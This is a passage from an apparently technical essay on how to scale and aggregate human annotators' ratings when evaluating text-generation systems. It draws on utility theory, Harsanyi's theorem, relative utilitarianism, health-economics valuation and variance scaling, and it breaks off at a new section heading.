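In the earlier example, Y won on the raw scores of annotators A, B and C, and X won after we stretched A's and B's scores. Utility theory allows this stretch but does not require it. Suppose all three also score two reference texts, and agree that one is the worst possible and the other the best. A gives them 50 and 70, B gives them 52 and 72, and C gives them 0 and 100.

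If we apply the formula to A, a raw score s becomes 100 · (s − 50) / 20, or 5s − 250. For B it becomes 5s − 260. These are the multipliers and offsets that made X win:

| Annotator | Worst reference | Best reference | Rescaled score | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 70 | 5s − 250 | 50 | 25 |
| B | 52 | 72 | 5s − 260 | 50 | 25 |
| C | 0 | 100 | s | 40 | 60 |
| Average | | | | 46.7 | 36.7 |

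Measured against the best and worst texts, A's preference for X over Y is stronger than it looked from her raw scores of 60 and 55. She considers X as good as an even chance of the best or the worst text, and Y only as good as a one-in-four chance of the best and a three-in-four chance of the worst.

The same ratings would support Y if A and B had also given the references 0 and 100. No ratings would need stretching, so Y would keep its lead of 57.3 to 54. The narrow range of A's and B's ratings would then mean that they really see little difference between X and Y.

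Reference scores are ratings too, so they contain random error, and a narrow range magnifies it. If A gave the best reference 65 instead of 70, her multiplier would be 100/15, or about 6.7, and her preference for X would grow from 25 points to 33. Having her score each reference several times and using the average would reduce this error.

Setting the distance between the best and worst outcomes to be the same for A and C is still a choice, because these outcomes don't show whether that distance matters equally to both. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (2013), which deals with medical decisions, acknowledges that the worst outcome in a set may not have the same value for every person, but then assumes that its utility functions are already on a common scale.

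### Is the condition necessary?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky call extremum equivalence sufficient when they introduce it, but in their limitations section they call it necessary for aggregating utility across annotators. They also argue that ratings cannot be averaged in open-ended tasks such as casual conversation, because the condition fails there. That argument works only if the condition is necessary. If it is only sufficient, researchers might still be able to average scores from annotators who don't meet it.

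It is only sufficient. Take any two outcomes G and H such that every annotator prefers G to H, whether or not they are anyone's best and worst. Require that G scores exactly d points more than H on everybody's scale. Then for each annotator i,

aᵢ · (uᵢ(G) − uᵢ(H)) = d,

which leaves only one possible value for aᵢ. The offsets are still free, but they cancel if every annotator scores both systems. So for ranking systems that everyone has scored, it is enough that annotators rank one pair of outcomes the same way and that researchers set the gap between them equal. If the annotators scored different systems, or if someone wants to read the average as a grade, researchers also have to fix the score of H, which fixes the offsets.

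Suppose A gives H and G the scores 55 and 65, B gives them 58 and 68, and C gives them 30 and 80. We multiply A's and B's scores by 4 and C's by 0.8, so that the gap between H and G is 40 points for every annotator. A and B now each prefer X by 20 points and C prefers Y by 16, so X has the higher average, even though no one identified a best or worst text.

A different pair could have made Y win. Suppose all three annotators had scored two other texts exactly 10 points apart. Using that pair to fix the scale would give each annotator a multiplier of 4. A and B would still prefer X by 20 points each, but C would prefer Y by 80. Any pair on which the annotators agree makes the average well defined, but different pairs can define different averages. The best and worst outcomes are one such pair, and the proof gives no reason to base the shared unit on them rather than on another.

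Sometimes researchers need no anchors. If every annotator prefers X, it has the higher average in any units. If the annotators disagree, a rough idea of how their units compare may be enough. In the example, X wins as long as the factor applied to A's and B's scores is more than twice the factor applied to C's, so a researcher who was confident of that could declare X the winner without knowing whether the ratio was 3 or 7. But when annotators disagree and nothing limits their units, either system can win. Researchers then need some limit on how the units compare, and extremum equivalence is one way to get it.

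### One anchor, and anchors for parts of an outcome

A single anchor is generally not enough to fix the scale. If everyone gives the worst text W a score of 0, each annotator can still use a·(u(x) − u(W)) with any positive a, so the unit remains arbitrary. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that magnitude estimation, in which annotators score a text relative to one arbitrary reference, partly addresses the problem but is not provably sufficient. Suppose the reference counts as 100 and an annotator gives 200 to a text that she thinks is twice as good. "Twice as good" has a meaning only if she has some zero in mind. If all annotators had the same zero in mind, such as a blank page, the method would work, but the blank page would then be a second anchor.

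Money could also supply the two anchors. In the 2002 paper, Boutilier notes that averaging over utility functions requires "calibration assumptions" and suggests that readers troubled by this could treat utility as expected monetary value. Everyone prefers 100 dollars to nothing, so the two amounts satisfy the condition on G and H. Researchers who used them would be assuming that 100 dollars is worth the same to every annotator, rich or poor.

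Anchors can also apply to one feature of an outcome at a time. A person choosing a flat may find it hard to compare whole flats but easy to compare kitchens. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) describes a procedure for such cases, where utility is a sum of terms that each depend on a few features. It asks about one group of features and holds certain others at a default level. Within the group, the best combination scores 1 and the worst 0, and a standard gamble between these two local anchors gives the score v of anything in between. To put the answer on the overall scale, one also needs the overall utilities of the two anchors:

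u(x) = v · u(local best) + (1 − v) · u(local worst).

Suppose a flat is worth 0.7 overall with the best kitchen and 0.6 with the worst. On a local scale where the worst kitchen scores 0 and the best scores 1, a kitchen that scores 0.5 makes the flat worth 0.65. If the flat is worth 0.9 in the best location and 0.3 in the worst, a location that scores 0.5 on its own local scale makes it worth 0.6. Going from 0 to 1 on the location scale therefore adds 0.6 to the flat's overall worth, six times the 0.1 added by going from 0 to 1 on the kitchen scale.

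Annotators who score a text separately for grammar and accuracy face the same difficulty, even if each scale has clear anchors. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky observe that researchers usually take the plain average of such scores, which assumes that every quality matters equally. They recommend asking annotators directly which system they prefer overall.

### What true extremes add

Even if any agreed pair of outcomes can fix the unit, the best and the worst are preferable because every other outcome lies between them.

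Suppose the anchors are two ordinary texts, H with a score of 20 and G with a score of 60, and an annotator reads a text x that she likes better than both. The usual lottery question has no answer, since she would rather have x than even a certainty of G. Researchers have to turn the question around and ask for the probability q at which she is indifferent between G for certain and a gamble that yields x with probability q and H otherwise. Then

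60 = q·v(x) + (1 − q)·20, so v(x) = 20 + 40/q.

If q is one half, x scores 100. If she would exchange G for a one-in-ten chance of x, x scores 420. No rating form has room for a score that high, and one such text could outweigh many ordinary opinions in an average over annotators. Small errors in q also become large errors in the score, which jumps from 420 to 820 if she says 5 percent instead of 10.

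If the two outcomes are true extremes, the lottery question always has an answer between 0 and 100 percent, so every text has a place on the scale. An error of 5 percentage points in the answer is an error of 5 points in the score, wherever the text lies on the scale. If a single text makes up 1 percent of a system's output, an annotator's opinion of it can change their average for the system by at most one point.

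### When annotators disagree about the worst outcome

Extremum equivalence fails if annotators agree on the best outcome but not on the worst. Suppose two annotators, D and E, score answers to factual questions. Both think a clear and correct answer is best. D thinks gibberish is the worst answer and puts a fluent but false answer halfway up the scale, because it at least reads well. E thinks the fluent but false answer is the worst, because people will believe it, and puts gibberish halfway up.

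System P gives the best answer 80 percent of the time and a fluent falsehood otherwise. System Q gives the best answer equally often and otherwise produces gibberish. D prefers P and E prefers Q. If the researchers fix gibberish at 0 and the best answer at 100, a falsehood scores 50 for D. For E, gibberish lies halfway between the falsehood and the best answer, so the falsehood must score −100. If they fix the falsehood at 0 instead, gibberish scores −100 for D and 50 for E. The systems' averages are then as follows:

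| Outcome fixed at 0 | D: P and Q | E: P and Q | Average of P | Average of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 90 and 80 | 60 and 80 | 75 | 80 |
| Fluent falsehood | 80 and 60 | 80 and 90 | 80 | 75 |

Q wins with one anchor and P wins with the other. Each anchor gives more weight to the ratings of the annotator who thinks something else is worse than that anchor, because she sees a smaller gap between it and the best answer.

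The result gets worse if the form doesn't allow negative scores. With gibberish at 0, E wants to give the falsehood −100 but can only enter 0. Her averages become 80 for both systems, so she appears indifferent although she prefers Q. The overall averages are 85 for P and 80 for Q, so the winner changes again. Nothing in the data would show that E wanted to give a score below 0. She might also ignore the instructions and keep 0 for falsehoods, and then her scores would no longer have the same anchors as D's.

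A researcher can check whether annotators agree on the worst outcome by showing them several bad outputs and asking which is worst. If the answers vary, the researcher can instead fix the scale with two outcomes that everyone ranks in the same order, and allow scores outside that range.

### Health states and the value of being dead

Health economists have averaged utilities with shared anchors for decades, though their lower anchor, being dead, is not the worst outcome. To compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that improve it, they count quality-adjusted life years, which weight each year by the patient's state of health. Full health has the value 1 and being dead has the value 0, so ten years in a state worth 0.7 count as seven years in full health. Researchers average the values that members of the public give to descriptions of health states, and public bodies use these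 averages when deciding which treatments a health service should pay for.

The zero has to be at death because treatments differ in how long patients live. Ten years in a state worth 0.4 come to 4, and five years in a state worth 0.9 come to 4.5. If we added 0.2 to the value of both states but left being dead at 0, the totals would be 6 and 5.5, and the longer life would score higher. An offset cancels when everyone scores the same systems, but here it is added once for every year of life.

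For most health states, the standard gamble works as it does for texts. A person imagines choosing between spending the rest of her life in the state and taking a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills her at once. If she is indifferent at p = 0.7, the state is worth 0.7.

Some people would rather be dead than live in certain states, such as constant extreme pain. The EQ-5D, a widely used questionnaire, describes health by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Its original version has three levels for each, making 243 possible states. In 1997, the health economist Paul Dolan published British values for these states, based on interviews with about 3,000 people. The worst state has an average value of −0.594.

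The lottery question has no answer for such a state, because the person would prefer even certain death. Interviewers can ask instead when she would be indifferent between dying for certain and a gamble that restores full health with probability p and otherwise leaves her in the state. If v is the state's value, then

0 = p·1 + (1 − p)·v, so v = −p / (1 − p).

At p = 0.5 the state is worth −1, at 0.9 it is worth −9, and at 0.99 it is worth −99. A few such answers can determine an average. If nine people value a state at 0.3 and the tenth values it at −9, the average is −0.63, and the group appears to consider the state worse than death although nine of the ten people do not.

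Researchers have often compressed the negative values so that none falls below −1, for example by recording −p instead of −p / (1 − p). The tenth person's −9 becomes −0.9, and the average rises to 0.18. This keeps her from outweighing the others, but her number is no longer a utility. An even chance of full health or the bad state has an expected value of −4 on her real scale, so she would rather die than take it. On the compressed scale its expected value is 0.05, which would mean she prefers it to death.

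### When two methods give the same state different values

Health economists have two common alternatives to the standard gamble. In the time trade-off, a person says how many years in full health would be as good to her as ten years in the health state being valued. If she says six, the state is worth 0.6. On a rating scale, she marks a point on a line between the worst and best states, much as annotators do, and researchers then adjust the marks so that being dead is at 0. Comparisons since the 1980s have found that the standard gamble usually gives the highest values, the time trade-off lower ones and rating scales the lowest.

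The proof at the start of this section shows that each person has only one utility function once two scores are fixed. So if two methods use the same anchors but give the same person's state values that differ by more than chance would explain, at least one of them is measuring something other than that person's utility.

The time trade-off can give the wrong value for a health state if people care less about the distant future. Suppose someone counts each of the first five years fully and each of the next five as half, so that ten years in full health count as 7.5. Ten years in a state worth 0.6 then count as 4.5, the same as four and a half years in full health. She would answer "four and a half years", and the researchers would record 0.45 instead of 0.6.

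The standard gamble can give wrong values because people often treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman fitted a curve to choices between money gambles in 1992 and estimated that, for gains, people treat a 90 percent chance as about 71 percent and a 10 percent chance as about 19 percent. If the same curve held for health, someone who considers a state worth 0.7 would reject a gamble with a 70 percent chance of full health, because she would treat that chance as about 53 percent. She would accept the gamble only at about 89 percent, and the researchers would record 0.89. The error is reversed for very bad states, so a state worth 0.19 would be recorded as about 0.10. People may weigh probabilities differently when their lives are at stake, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

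Fear of loss can push the values up as well. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, which includes death among the outcomes of its gambles, notes that researchers usually assume people judge a standard gamble relative to the certain option, so that full health looks like a gain and death like a loss. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, a person who considers a state worth 0.7 accepts the gamble only when the probability p of full health reaches about 0.82, the solution of p · 0.3 = (1 − p) · 2 · 0.7. The health economist Han Bleichrodt argued in 2002 that such effects together bias the standard gamble upwards, while in the time trade-off they work in both directions and may partly cancel.

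If researchers knew a person's probability curve, they could undo the distortion by converting her 0.89 back to 0.7. But the curve varies from person to person. If two people share both anchors and value a state at 0.7, but one takes probabilities at face value and the other follows Tversky and Kahneman's curve, the standard gamble will record 0.70 for the first and 0.89 for the second.

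## Scaling each annotator by their own best and worst outcomes

Shared anchors only work as intended if annotators agree on the best and the worst outcome. Researchers can do without this agreement if they give each annotator's own worst outcome the score 0 and her own best outcome the score 1, whatever those outcomes are. Write Wᵢ and Bᵢ for annotator i's worst and best outcomes. Her score for an outcome x is then

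vᵢ(x) = (uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(Wᵢ)) / (uᵢ(Bᵢ) − uᵢ(Wᵢ)).

This is the formula for shared anchors on a 0-to-1 scale, except that W and B now vary from person to person. Relative utilitarianism is the rule that adds up or averages these scores.

Scaling each annotator separately gives a sensible answer for annotators D and E, who disagreed about whether gibberish or a fluent falsehood was worst and each put the other's worst answer halfway up the scale. With a shared zero, the winner depended on which of the two answers the researchers fixed at 0. If each annotator has her own zero, D scores system P at 0.9 and Q at 0.8, while E scores P at 0.8 and Q at 0.9. The systems tie, as they should when two people's opinions mirror each other, and no score falls below 0.

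### Harsanyi's theorem

Why add up utilities at all? The economist John Harsanyi gave an answer in 1955. Suppose every member of a group satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and the group's own ranking of lotteries satisfies them too. Suppose also that the group respects unanimity: if everyone finds lottery p at least as good as q, so does the group, and if someone also strictly prefers p, then the group prefers p. (Economists call this the Pareto condition.) Harsanyi proved that the group must then rank lotteries by a weighted sum of its members' expected utilities,

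v₀(p) = w₁v₁(p) + … + wₙvₙ(p) + c,

where all the weights are positive. Here the vᵢ can be any von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions that represent the members' preferences. The argument has three steps:

1. If p and q give every member the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so the group must be indifferent too. The group's value for a lottery therefore depends only on its members' expected utilities.
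2. If we mix two lotteries half and half, each member's expected utility lies halfway between its values for the two, and so does the group's. The same is true of other proportions, so the group's value has to be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities plus a constant.
3. If one member's expected utility rises and nobody else's changes, the group must prefer the change. Her weight is therefore positive.

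The last step assumes that such a change is possible for each member. Harsanyi left this assumption implicit, but Karni and Weymark (2024) state it as a separate condition in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*. It requires that, for each person, there are two lotteries between which she has a preference and everyone else is indifferent. Under this condition, the weights are unique once we have chosen the members' utility functions.

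But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. In the earlier example, annotators A and B preferred system X by 5 points each, and C preferred Y by 20. Y wins with equal weights, but X wins with weights of 5, 5 and 1. Both rankings satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions. Choosing different utility functions for the same people doesn't determine the weights either, because multiplying A's utilities by 5 and dividing her weight by 5 leaves the sum unchanged.

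One can also question whether a group should treat risk as a person does. Suppose one system always writes in a style that only A likes, while another writes half its texts in A's favourite style and half in B's. If A and B have equal weights and like their styles equally, the two systems tie, although only the second ever writes in a style that B likes. The economist Peter Diamond raised this kind of objection in 1967. In *Quantifying Inefficiency*, Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) accept that such a sum ignores how a loss is distributed, but they want to measure only the total loss.

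Another objection, from the economist Amartya Sen, is that the numbers in the sum may not measure how well off anyone is. For someone who dislikes gambles, a story that feels halfway up the scale can have a utility of 0.7, and the sum in Harsanyi's theorem uses the 0.7. Karni and Weymark reply with an explicit value judgement that differences in these utilities are what should count when people's interests conflict.

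### Axioms that make the weights equal

Relative utilitarianism scales each person's utilities from 0 to 1, then sets every weight to 1. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, derive this rule from four axioms, most of them simplified from those in Dhillon and Mertens's *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999).

They imagine someone watching a planner who chooses for many groups and knows what the members of each group prefer. The planner's choices show the rate at which she trades one person's chance of a best outcome against another's. If she is indifferent to a change that raises i's chance of getting his best outcome instead of his worst by 10 percentage points and lowers j's by 20, then i counts twice as much as j. Each axiom restricts how this rate can vary.

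| Axiom | Requirement | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto | The planner respects unanimity | Zero or negative weights |
| Separability | The rate between two people depends only on their own preferences | Extra weight for someone because her taste is unusual in the group |
| Invariance | The rate stays the same when someone changes her mind about a redundant option | Less weight for someone because the planner thinks her taste is bad |
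| Anonymity | If people exchange preferences, they exchange treatment | Extra weight for particular people |

The invariance axiom has the most surprising consequence. Suppose everyone except one annotator is indifferent between texts a, b and c, and she places b somewhere between the other two. Some gamble between a and c is then equivalent to b for every member of the group, which makes b redundant. If she changes her mind only about how close b is to a, the axiom requires her weight to stay the same. Börgers and Choo show that a chain of such small changes can lead from any of the preferences they consider to any other, so her weight can't depend on her preferences at all.

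According to Börgers and Choo, Dhillon and Mertens defended their version of the axiom by pointing out that such a change does not alter the group's possible combinations of expected utilities. In place of a separability axiom, they used a weak monotonicity axiom and continuity, which forbids sudden jumps in the group's ranking. Without continuity, their other axioms would allow a person's weight to depend on how many others share her preferences.

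Börgers and Choo's proof requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people. When the options are texts, there are easily enough, because the number of possible texts is practically unlimited. A more important limit is that Börgers and Choo only describe a planner whose choices satisfy the axioms. They say that whether she ought to satisfy them is irrelevant to their result.

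Karni and Weymark do make a claim about what a group ought to do, and they need only one axiom besides Harsanyi's. They measure how strongly a person prefers p to q by vᵢ(p) − vᵢ(q), with her utilities scaled from 0 to 1. This is the increase in her chance of getting her best outcome that would be worth as much to her as switching from q to p. Their impartiality axiom applies when exactly two people, j and k, care whether the group chooses p or q. If j prefers p as strongly as k prefers q, the group has to be indifferent. Call the strength of both preferences d. Harsanyi's sum then gives

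wⱼ·d − wₖ·d = 0,

so j and k have the same weight, and repeating this for every pair makes all the weights equal.

The same proof would work with a different measure of strength. Suppose we decided that k's differences count double. The axiom would then require indifference when j's difference is 2d and k's is d. Harsanyi's sum would give wⱼ·2d = wₖ·d, so k would get twice j's weight. The weights therefore depend on the choice of unit, and the proof can't establish which unit is right. Karni and Weymark acknowledge this and justify their measure on ethical grounds. It treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being "even if they do not".

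### Arrow's objection

Kenneth Arrow discussed scaling everyone from 0 to 1 in 1951 and, as Gonczarowski and Segev report, called it "extremely unsatisfactory". His complaint was that an option nobody wants can change the result. Annotators R and S have the same utilities for three texts, and T has different ones:

| Text | R and S, each | T | Rescaled sum with a and b only | Rescaled sum with a, b and c |
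|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2.2 |
| b | 8 | 10 | 1 | 2.6 |
| c | 0 | 0 | not on the list | 0 |

If only texts a and b are on the list, R and S each score a at 1 and b at 0, while T does the opposite, so a wins by 2 to 1. When text c is added, it becomes everyone's zero because everyone ranks it last. R and S now score b at 0.8, because they consider it nearly as good as a compared with c, and T scores a at only 0.2. Text b now wins by 2.6 to 2.2, although nobody has changed her mind about a and b.

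In annotation, this can happen by accident, because annotators often score different items and researchers know only the best and worst items each one saw. An annotator who happens to get a terrible text has less influence on the choice between two decent ones, because the difference between them is a smaller part of her range. If R and S see c and T doesn't, b wins by 2.6 to 2. If only T sees c, a wins by 2.2 to 1. In the PRISM study, participants rated different replies, so the worst reply one person saw may have been ordinary by someone else's standards.

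An annotator who scores a thousand texts is more likely to meet something extreme than one who scores twenty, so rescaling tends to give less weight per text to annotators who score more texts. A single error can also reduce an annotator's weight. If her scores run from 60 to 90 and she once enters 0 by mistake, her range triples from 30 points to 90, and the rescaled differences between her other scores shrink to a third of their former size.

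### What a further option can reveal

Defenders of the rule can reply that c is relevant, because we can only tell how strongly someone prefers a to b by comparing both with something else. With two texts, every preference looks equally strong. Karni and Weymark cite a related suggestion by von Neumann and Morgenstern that, with three outcomes, a standard gamble can compare the gaps between them. R is indifferent between b and a gamble with an 80 percent chance of a and a 20 percent chance of c, so for R the gap between a and b is a quarter of the gap between b and c. T is indifferent between a and a gamble with a 20 percent chance of b and an 80 percent chance of c, so the gap between a and b is most of T's range. On this view, the first result was wrong because it ignored these differences in strength of preference, which adding c revealed.

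This explains why c should affect our opinion, but another option might change our opinion again. Suppose we add a text d, which R and S rate 0 and T rates −90, perhaps because it insults people like T. T's range is now 100 points wide, so T's scaled ratings are 0.92 for a and 1 for b, and text a wins by 2.92 to 2.6. The comparison with c suggested that T cares a lot about the choice between a and b, but the comparison with d suggests that T hardly cares.

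Gonczarowski and Segev report that Dhillon and Mertens assume the list includes, from the start, each person's best and worst alternatives in a universal set. This avoids such reversals because no added alternative can extend anyone's range. Researchers can do something similar by giving every annotator the same broad set of reference texts, even if annotators disagree about which is worst. For open-ended text, however, the universal set includes everything anyone could write, so no reference set is sure to contain the texts each annotator would rate best and worst.

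Any rule that relies only on people's preferences between gambles must break one of the conditions in Arrow's impossibility theorem. Relative utilitarianism breaks the condition that a comparison of two options ignore any third. Shared anchors break it too, because the comparison of a and b depends on where annotators place both relative to the references. But the references are fixed in advance, so adding another text to the list doesn't change how a and b compare.

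Gonczarowski and Segev propose a fix for options like c. They set each person's scale using only options on the Pareto frontier, giving 0 to her worst and 1 to her best. An option, which may be a gamble, is on the frontier if no other option is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. In Arrow's example, everyone prefers both a and b to c, so c is not on the frontier. R and S still score a at 1 and b at 0, and T does the opposite. Text a therefore wins by 2 to 1 with or without c, even though c now scores well below 0.

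An unpopular option can still change the result if one person likes it best. Suppose we replace c with a text that R and S rate 0 and T rates 11, one point above b. The new text is on the frontier because T rates nothing else as high. R and S now each give b 0.8, and T gives it 8/9, so b wins by about 2.49 to 2, although the new text scores only 1.

This scaling is also a problem if the list includes the shared best text that extremum equivalence requires. Everyone prefers that text to all the others, so it is the only text on the frontier, and each annotator's best and worst outcomes there are the same. Gonczarowski and Segev exclude such cases. To use their method, researchers would have to leave the shared best text off the list and compare only the systems' actual output.

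### Equal ranges and equal stakes

Scaling each annotator's ratings from their worst outcome to their best gives everyone the same range, but some annotators may care much less than others about the difference between those outcomes, even if they all see the same complete list. Suppose a lawyer has to sign a translated contract and two colleagues only have to file it. On scales from 0 to 1, the lawyer rates translation system Y 0.6 higher than system X, and her colleagues each rate X 0.4 higher than Y because its layout is neater. X wins by 0.8 to 0.6. But suppose the lawyer would work ten extra hours to get her best translation instead of her worst, while each colleague would work only six extra minutes. Measured in hours of work, her preference for Y comes to 6 hours and their combined preference for X comes to 0.08 hours, so Y would win.

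This problem has arisen in research on taste. The psychologist Linda Bartoshuk studied inherited differences in how people taste a chemical called PROP, which some find intensely bitter and others hardly taste. She called the most sensitive people supertasters, and found that other tastes are often stronger for them too. Researchers had often compared such groups on scales with a top label like "strongest imaginable taste", but people base what they can imagine on the tastes they know. If everything tastes twice as strong to one person as to another, both may rate the same sugar solution halfway up the scale, and the data won't show the difference between them.

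Bartoshuk avoided this problem by having people match tastes to something unrelated, such as the loudness of a sound. Supertasters chose louder sounds for the same taste. The method assumes that supertasters and other people hear sounds as equally loud on average. Individuals may still differ in hearing, so it works better for comparing groups than for comparing two particular people. Her later scales put the strongest imaginable sensation of any kind at the top, so that the top label depended less on taste.

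Surveys of well-being have the same problem. In the 1960s, the psychologist Hadley Cantril asked people to describe the best and worst lives they could imagine for themselves, then to place their present lives on a ladder between the two. Gallup still uses a version of this question around the world, and the World Happiness Report compares countries by their average answers. Two people on the fifth step both think they are halfway up, but one may be hoping for a secure job and the other for fame. Someone can also move up the ladder by giving up a hope, because the best life she imagines is then closer to the one she has. The ladder does measure how people judge their lives by their own standards, as Cantril intended. But averaging the answers to find out how well off people are also assumes that a step is worth the same to each of them.

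An annotator who scores stories between the best and the worst she can imagine is using a ladder of this kind. A novelist may give a story a lower score than a casual reader does because she can imagine a better one. The novelist may also care more about the difference between a good story and a bad one. Rescaling both people's scores to run from 0 to 1 doesn't separate these two differences between them.

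Shared anchors solve the first problem, because both people now compare the story with the same two texts, but they don't solve the second. For example, if researchers fix water at 0 and a strong PROP solution at 100, a supertaster and someone who can barely taste PROP both give those scores, even though the difference in taste is much larger for the supertaster. Likewise, the lawyer and her colleagues could agree on the best and worst translations and still have very different amounts to lose.

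Shared anchors make the problem easier to investigate. Researchers know which two outcomes the scale refers to, so they can ask how much time or money each person would lose by getting the worse outcome instead of the better one. They can then give some people more weight, or decide that a fair procedure gives everyone the same say whatever the stakes. If each person's scale uses their own best and worst outcomes, researchers first have to find out what those outcomes are.

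### A unit made from a change that everyone values

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, look for a common unit in changes instead of fixed outcomes. Suppose a change can turn any option x into a better one, in larger or smaller amounts. Write φₜ(x) for the option that results from adding an amount t to x. The change is a common unit for a group's utility functions if

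uᵢ(φₜ(x)) = uᵢ(x) + t

for every person i, every option x and every amount t that is possible. In other words, one more unit is worth exactly one point to everybody, wherever they start. Money is the simplest case, if each person values an extra dollar equally however much she has. A change can only serve as a unit if everyone counts it as an improvement and adding the same amount to two options never changes which one a person prefers.

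Choosing such a unit fixes each person's utility function except for its offset. Caradonna and Raines prove that, as with comparable units in general, the plain sum of utilities is the only rule that meets conditions like Arrow's.

They show that, for preferences between gambles, different units lead to three well-known rules. The examples below apply their results to systems that produce text.

- The unit can be a small shift of probability in a direction that everyone likes, for instance from text H to a better text G. Everybody's gap between H and G is then the same size, as when researchers fix the scale with an agreed pair. The result is Harsanyi's weighted sum, with weights that depend on the pair.
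- If the shift is from the worst text to the best, everyone's range becomes equal and the sum is that of relative utilitarianism. Caradonna and Raines's example uses sums of money, and everyone wants the largest and likes the smallest least. It is therefore also a case of shared anchors.
- The unit can instead increase the probability of every text except the worst by the same proportion and reduce the probability of the worst to match. If everyone's worst text has utility 0, a 10 percent increase raises one person's expected utility from 20 to 22 and another's from 50 to 55. Both count as the same gain. The common unit then applies to the logarithms of utilities, and adding logarithms ranks options in the same way as multiplying the utilities. Economists call this the Nash product.

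The choice of unit can change which system wins, even if annotators agree on the best and worst texts. Suppose J and K both put the worst text at 0 and the best at 100. J's ratings average 80 for system X and 45 for system Y, and K's average 20 and 45. X wins on this scale, with a mean of 50 to Y's 45. Suppose also that both annotators prefer text G to text H, J by 50 points and K by 10. If we rescale each annotator's ratings so that this gap equals one unit, J prefers X by 0.7 units and K prefers Y by 2.5, so Y wins.

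| One unit is | Calculation for X | Calculation for Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shift from the worst text to the best | 80 + 20 = 100 | 45 + 45 = 90 | X |
| A shift from H to G | 80/50 + 20/10 = 3.6 | 45/50 + 45/10 = 5.4 | Y |
| A proportional increase in every text but the worst | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | 45 × 45 = 2,025 | Y |

Caradonna and Raines prove that if a group's preferences are varied enough, these units and combinations of them are the only ones available. So one can't apply just any curve to people's utilities and claim that the results share a unit. They say that choosing between the units still takes "additional economic or normative considerations", and they don't claim that the numbers measure how strongly anyone feels. A supertaster and a non-taster may both prefer water to PROP. Counting the change from PROP to water as one unit for each would be consistent, but it wouldn't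 make the change equally important to them.

Their approach also clarifies Arrow's example. If the list contains only a and b, there is no common unit, because every shift of probability that pleases R and S displeases T. Adding c allows changes that all three people welcome, such as a shift from c to b. This supports the defenders' claim that c provides information about intensity, but more than one unit is now possible. If the unit is a shift from c to b, b wins. If the unit is a shift to b from an even mixture of a and c, it is worth 3 points each to R and S on their original scales and 9 points to T. Dividing each person's scores by those values makes a win by about 6.9 to 6.4.

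D and E can also have a common unit, although they disagree about the worst answer. With each annotator's own extremes at 0 and 100, shifting one percentage point of probability from an even mixture of gibberish and falsehoods to the best answer is worth 0.75 points to each of them. So the scales that made P and Q tie share a unit, even though their zeros differ.

Someone still has to decide which change should count equally for everyone. Preferences show which changes everyone welcomes, and facts about people's lives may show who has more at stake, but how much weight to give those stakes is a question of fairness.

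### Scaling by variance

The philosophers William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord argued in 2020 for equalising the variance of people's utilities instead of their range. They wanted each person, or each moral theory that someone is unsure about, to have an equal say. The rule divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which measures how far they typically lie from her average. (Researchers often process ratings in a similar way to correct for scale use, but here the aim is to give people equal influence.)

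Range depends only on the two extremes, so it gives more influence to people who put many outcomes near the ends of the scale. In the following example, two annotators use the middle of the scale and one annotator does not:

| Text | Two moderate annotators, each | One all-or-nothing annotator |
|---|---|---|
| a | 100 | 0 |
| b | 55 | 100 |
| c | 45 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 100 |

All three annotators' scores have a range of 100. If we add up the scores, b wins with 210 against 200 for a. But the standard deviation is about 35.5 for each moderate annotator and 50 for the third. If we divide each annotator's scores by their standard deviation before adding, a wins by about 5.6 to 5.1, because the moderate annotators' 45-point preference for a now counts for more.

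Calculating a variance requires deciding which options to include and how much weight to give each one. Adding ten near-copies of text d wouldn't change anyone's range, but it would change the standard deviations. Arrow's objection also applies to variance scaling. When only a and b are on the list, the standard deviation is 1 for R and S and 4 for T, and a wins. Adding c makes the standard deviation about 4.3 for all three, so b wins, as it would with the original utilities.

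Unequal stakes are as much of a problem as before. If someone barely cares about any of the options, dividing her ratings by their small standard deviation makes her preferences as influential as everyone else's. This is closer to giving people an equal vote than to giving their welfare equal concern.

### How exaggeration pays on a bounded scale

So far, we have assumed that annotators report their utilities honestly. If they want a particular system to win, they may do better by exaggerating. Suppose an annotator's true utilities are 100 for system X, 70 for Y and 0 for Z, and the other annotators' scores put Y ahead of X by a total of 50 points, with Z far behind. If she is honest, her scores reduce Y's lead by 30 points, and Y wins by 20. If she gives Y a 0, her scores favor X by 100 points, and X wins by 50. Rescaling by range can't correct this, because her exaggerated scores already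 run from 0 to 100.

What she should report depends on which systems she expects to be close. If Y and Z are the leaders, she should give Y 100 to keep Z from winning. Suppose she has no idea which pair will be close. Suppose also that her chance of tipping the result from one system to another is proportional to the gap she reports between them, with the same factor for every pair. Her expected gain is then proportional to

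Σ (reported gap) × (true gap),

summed over all pairs of systems. On a bounded scale, this sum is largest if she gives the maximum to every system above her own average and the minimum to every system below it. Her average is about 57, so she should report 100 for X and Y and 0 for Z. Her reports then show which systems she approves of, but not by how much.

Variance scaling removes this incentive as long as she doesn't know which systems are close. If her reported scores must have a fixed variance, the same sum is largest when the reported gaps are proportional to the true ones, so honest reporting is best. But if she knows that the contest is between X and Y, exaggerating helps her again. Her honest scores put X about 0.7 standard deviations ahead of Y, while reporting 100 for X, 0 for Y and 50 for Z increases the lead to about 2.4.

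An annotator who is paid by the hour and doesn't know which system wrote which text has little reason to do any of this. The risk is greater when people rate a product they use and hope to change, or when they can recognise a system they helped to build. Researchers can reduce this risk by hiding the systems' names and mixing their outputs, so that annotators can't identify the system they are rating.

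## Translation and synthetic speech, with human work as the top of the scale

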